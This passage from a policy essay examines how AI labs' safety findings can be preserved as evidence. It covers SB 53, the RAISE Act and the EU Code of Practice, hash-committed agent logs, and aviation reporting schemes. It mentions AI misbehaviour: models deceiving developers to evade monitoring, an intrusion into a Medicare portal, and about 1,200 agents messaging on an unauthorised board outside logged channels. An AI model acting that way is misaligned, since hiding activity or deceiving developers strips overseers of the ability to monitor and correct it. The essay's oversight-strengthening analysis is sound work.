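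Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so the victims' lawyers can still question a researcher under oath about how many tasks the model completed, if they know to ask. A published hash might prompt them to. In US federal courts, a party that withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to challenge the claim, usually by listing its date, author and recipients. The list could therefore show that the evaluator's report reached a certain manager on 3 March, even if nobody outside the laboratory ever reads the report.

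Companies can also delete records on a schedule. In the United States, a general duty to preserve documents begins only when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it deletes messages after that point to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were damaging. Google let many employee chats auto-delete after 24 hours, and in 2023 a judge told the jury in an antitrust case that it could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. A laboratory that deletes its test transcripts every month, long before anyone is hurt, usually doesn't run this risk unless a specific law requires it to keep them.

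### Records that governments already collect

A company can't delete or redate a report once a government office has its own copy. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring reports from developers of the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has a voluntary code.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

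All developers covered by the law must also report critical safety incidents, which are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

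The evaluator's score of 37 isn't an incident under this definition. The laboratory might report it to Cal OES in a summary, possibly three months later, but only if it treats the score as part of an assessment of internal use. Otherwise the first outside record may come when the laboratory releases the model, because a large developer must then publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

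The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't count either, since it caused no known injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

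SB 53's whistleblower rules may produce better evidence of what a company knew than its incident reports do. A large developer must give employees who work on these risks an internal channel for anonymous warnings, and must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the warnings and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. If a researcher used the channel on 3 March, the directors should have received the warning within about three months. The company keeps these records itself, but the researcher could timestamp a hash of the warning and of each update.

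New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses much of California's wording, but its reporting period starts earlier. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The governor had proposed 15 days, and only once an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

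Under California's rule, a company that is still investigating can say that it hasn't yet discovered an incident. OpenAI spent about a month "validating" the Medicare breach. New York's rule would make such a delay hard to justify for an incident it covered. The rule also makes internal notes riskier for the company, because an engineer's message on Monday could show that a report was due by Thursday.

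The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission would be able to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. The Code's text, on the same site, sets the deadline for a first incident report by the type of harm. Companies then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

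| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | discovering a critical safety incident | determining that one has occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident, even if the causal link is only reasonably likely |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
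| Recipient | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, a suitable public authority | a new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable public authority | the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office accepts | no separate quarterly summary |
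| Confidentiality | exempt from public-records requests | exempt from public-records requests | the AI Act's confidentiality rules bind the authorities |
| What the company must keep | the full text of anything it redacted from a published document, for 5 years | the same | incident records for at least 5 years; descriptions of evaluations and their results for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market |

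The state laws' five-year rule wouldn't cover the evaluator's transcripts, because it applies only to passages that the company removed from documents it had to publish. But if the laboratory signed the Code and released the model in May 2026, it would have to keep a detailed description of its own evaluations and their results until at least May 2036. It would have to show this description to the AI Office on request, but these terms don't require an outside timestamp, so a dishonest company could revise the description before anyone asked.

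A company that doesn't yet have some of the information the Code requires about an incident must say so in its report. The authorities then hold a dated statement of what the company said it didn't know, which investigators can later compare with its internal messages.

These confidentiality rules stop a journalist from getting the report through a public-records request, but they don't give the company immunity. Both state laws leave other legal remedies in place, so the victims could still ask a court to order the laboratory to produce its own copy. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether that principle will hold in practice.

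Outsiders will learn little from the filings, because the states' annual reports on incidents will combine them and leave out names. California's first report, from Cal OES, is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and New York's first is due a year later. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California is carrying out its law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that the state still has to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

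Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The evaluator could use the portal to report an incident that the laboratory hadn't reported. Cal OES has to review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public.

California could get much stronger evidence by asking companies to add one line to each summary with a salted hash of the full assessment. Cal OES wouldn't have to store the dangerous details. If it later demanded the assessment, it could check whether the company had changed it since submitting the summary.

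### Committing to a log at fixed intervals

All of these reports depend on the company deciding that something is worth reporting. A 2026 proposal would remove that decision for the work of a company's own AI agents. The company would keep a private log of its agents' actions and publish a commitment to the log at fixed intervals, whether or not anything had happened. The proposal suggests an interval of 50 milliseconds.

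One simple way to build this is to compute, at each tick t,

```
a(t) = H( a(t−1), r(t), s(t) )
```

Here a(t) is the value the company publishes, r(t) is the root of a Merkle tree of all entries since the last tick, and s(t) is a fresh secret salt. As with linked timestamps, the company can't insert or remove an entry later without changing every value after it. If outsiders save the values as they appear, or a timestamp authority stamps them, the company can't replace them.

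If a court orders the company to hand over its log for 19 June, the company has to supply the entries and the salt for every tick that day. If it leaves out an embarrassing entry, the recomputed root won't match. It also can't claim that the log for that hour was empty, because it would have to open those ticks to prove it. The company can still refuse to open the log or claim to have lost it, but everyone will know that a log existed.

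At 20 values a second and 64 bytes each, the company would publish about 110 megabytes a day, which is trivial for a company that runs billions of agent sessions. Publishing once a minute would be enough to settle most disputes about who knew what. A shorter interval helps because an agent can rewrite a file in much less than a minute, and the commitment protects only entries that are still intact when the company publishes the next value.

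People who discussed the idea worried that publishing one hash for each agent session could let rivals estimate how much work a company gives to AI. Rivals could also see whether activity fell when the staff went home, which would suggest how closely people supervise the agents. The company could hide these patterns by publishing extra hashes of random data, but publishing at fixed intervals is better because the rate never changes.

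Without the secret salt, an outsider could compute what the next value would be if nothing had happened, and a match would show that the agents were idle. Opening an entry could also reveal roughly how many other entries the same tree held. The proposal would avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry belongs to the log and that the company has only added to it.

Even if somebody broke the hash function, nobody could recover a day of transcripts from the published hashes, since countless different logs would produce the same values. This matters to companies, which already try hard to stop competitors from training models on their agents' work. An attacker could at most confirm guesses about short entries. A salt longer than the hash should prevent even that, because nearly every guess would then match with some salt. Forgery is a more realistic danger, which companies can address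 by timestamping old evidence again before the hash function is broken. Brömme uses SHA-512 in the examples as a cautious choice for records that have to last.

The log's main weakness is that it contains only what the software captured. In the incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A log of only approved channels would have missed them. Brömme suggests checking the log against an independent record of the events it should contain, such as another system's record of the same tool calls.

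Brömme would commit to important events immediately, such as human approvals and changes to an agent's permissions, and put routine messages into periodic batches. This saves money, but a company shouldn't be free to leave events out of the batches, because that would give it back the choice that fixed intervals are meant to remove. Nobody appears to have tested either design at the scale of a large AI company.

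### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which runs a reporting system for the aviation regulator, the FAA, but cannot punish them.

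NASA removes the names from the reports and returns a date-stamped strip to each sender. If the FAA later finds that the sender broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspend their licence, provided that:

- they file the report within 10 days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that they were unfit to fly;
- the FAA hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years.

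The strip is a kind of timestamp. The pilot can use it to prove that they filed a report by a certain date, even though NASA keeps no record of who sent it. The pilot avoids the penalty, but the FAA can still record the violation.

Protecting people who report leads to more reports. Denmark made reports by aviation staff confidential and largely free of punishment in 2001, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the next. How many accidents such systems have prevented is much harder to estimate. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved. The number of reports can't be used to estimate accidents prevented, because it depends on how willing people are to report.

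Airlines can disclose their own violations too. If an airline tells the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out, and fixes the problem, the FAA usually closes the case without a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for several days with an FAA supervisor's consent. After FAA inspectors complained to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. The disclosure was proof that Southwest knew the aircraft were overdue for inspection while they were still carrying passengers.

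The chemical industry gives a closer parallel to sealed findings. US law required companies to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk. In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency offered to cap the fines for late reports, which led companies to hand over more than 10,000 studies they hadn't reported.

A waiver of fines would matter less to an AI company. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, and New York at most $3 million for repeat violations. A large laboratory has much more to fear from private lawsuits, and aviation's protection doesn't reliably cover lawsuits. One US judge gave partial protection to pilots' reports to their airline's safety programme after a crash in Colombia, but another refused to do so after a crash in Kentucky.

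To change a laboratory's behaviour, the law would probably have to limit how victims can use a report in court, which could take away their best evidence. US medicine has had a compromise since 2005. Hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to outside safety organisations under a legal privilege that doesn't cover patients' original records. An AI version could protect a researcher's candid opinion of what went wrong while leaving the transcripts, scores and dates available to the court. It shouldn't protect a company that learned of a serious danger and did nothing.

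### Four arrangements compared

| | Who can suppress a record? | Who can open it? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary hash | the company, by not sealing the finding or never opening it | anyone with the document and the salt | almost nothing |
| Outside custodian | the company before the deposit; the custodian afterwards | whoever the deposit's rules allow, or a court | fees, and the risk of a leak |
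| Filing with a regulator | the company, by deciding that nothing reportable happened | the regulator and the agencies it shares the filing with | staff and lawyers' time, and fines for late reports |
| Continuous log | whoever controls what the software captures; the company can also refuse to open the log, but not secretly | the company, voluntarily or under a court order | engineering work, years of storage, and a large body of possible evidence against the company |

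A continuous log is the hardest of these to edit afterwards, but it records what agents did, not what managers decided in a meeting, and it doesn't show that anyone looked at the entries. A filing with a regulator covers far less, but it is much better evidence of what people knew, because somebody at the company has to write it and somebody at the agency receives it.

A custodian who reads the document is more useful than one who only stores it. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the public report. The employee escrows described earlier are valuable because the company can't stop a deposit it doesn't know about.

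Voluntarily timestamping a hash of a finding is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to abuse. It suits outside evaluators better than AI labs, because evaluators are less likely to be sued over the model and their reputations depend on having warned people in time.

Few laboratories are likely to adopt a continuous log on their own, since it could be used as evidence against them while competitors kept no such record. A law that applied to every large developer would remove that disadvantage. California could start by requiring each developer to include the latest value from its log in the quarterly summary it sends to Cal OES. That value, a few dozen characters long, would commit the developer to the log's contents up to that day without letting Cal OES read them.
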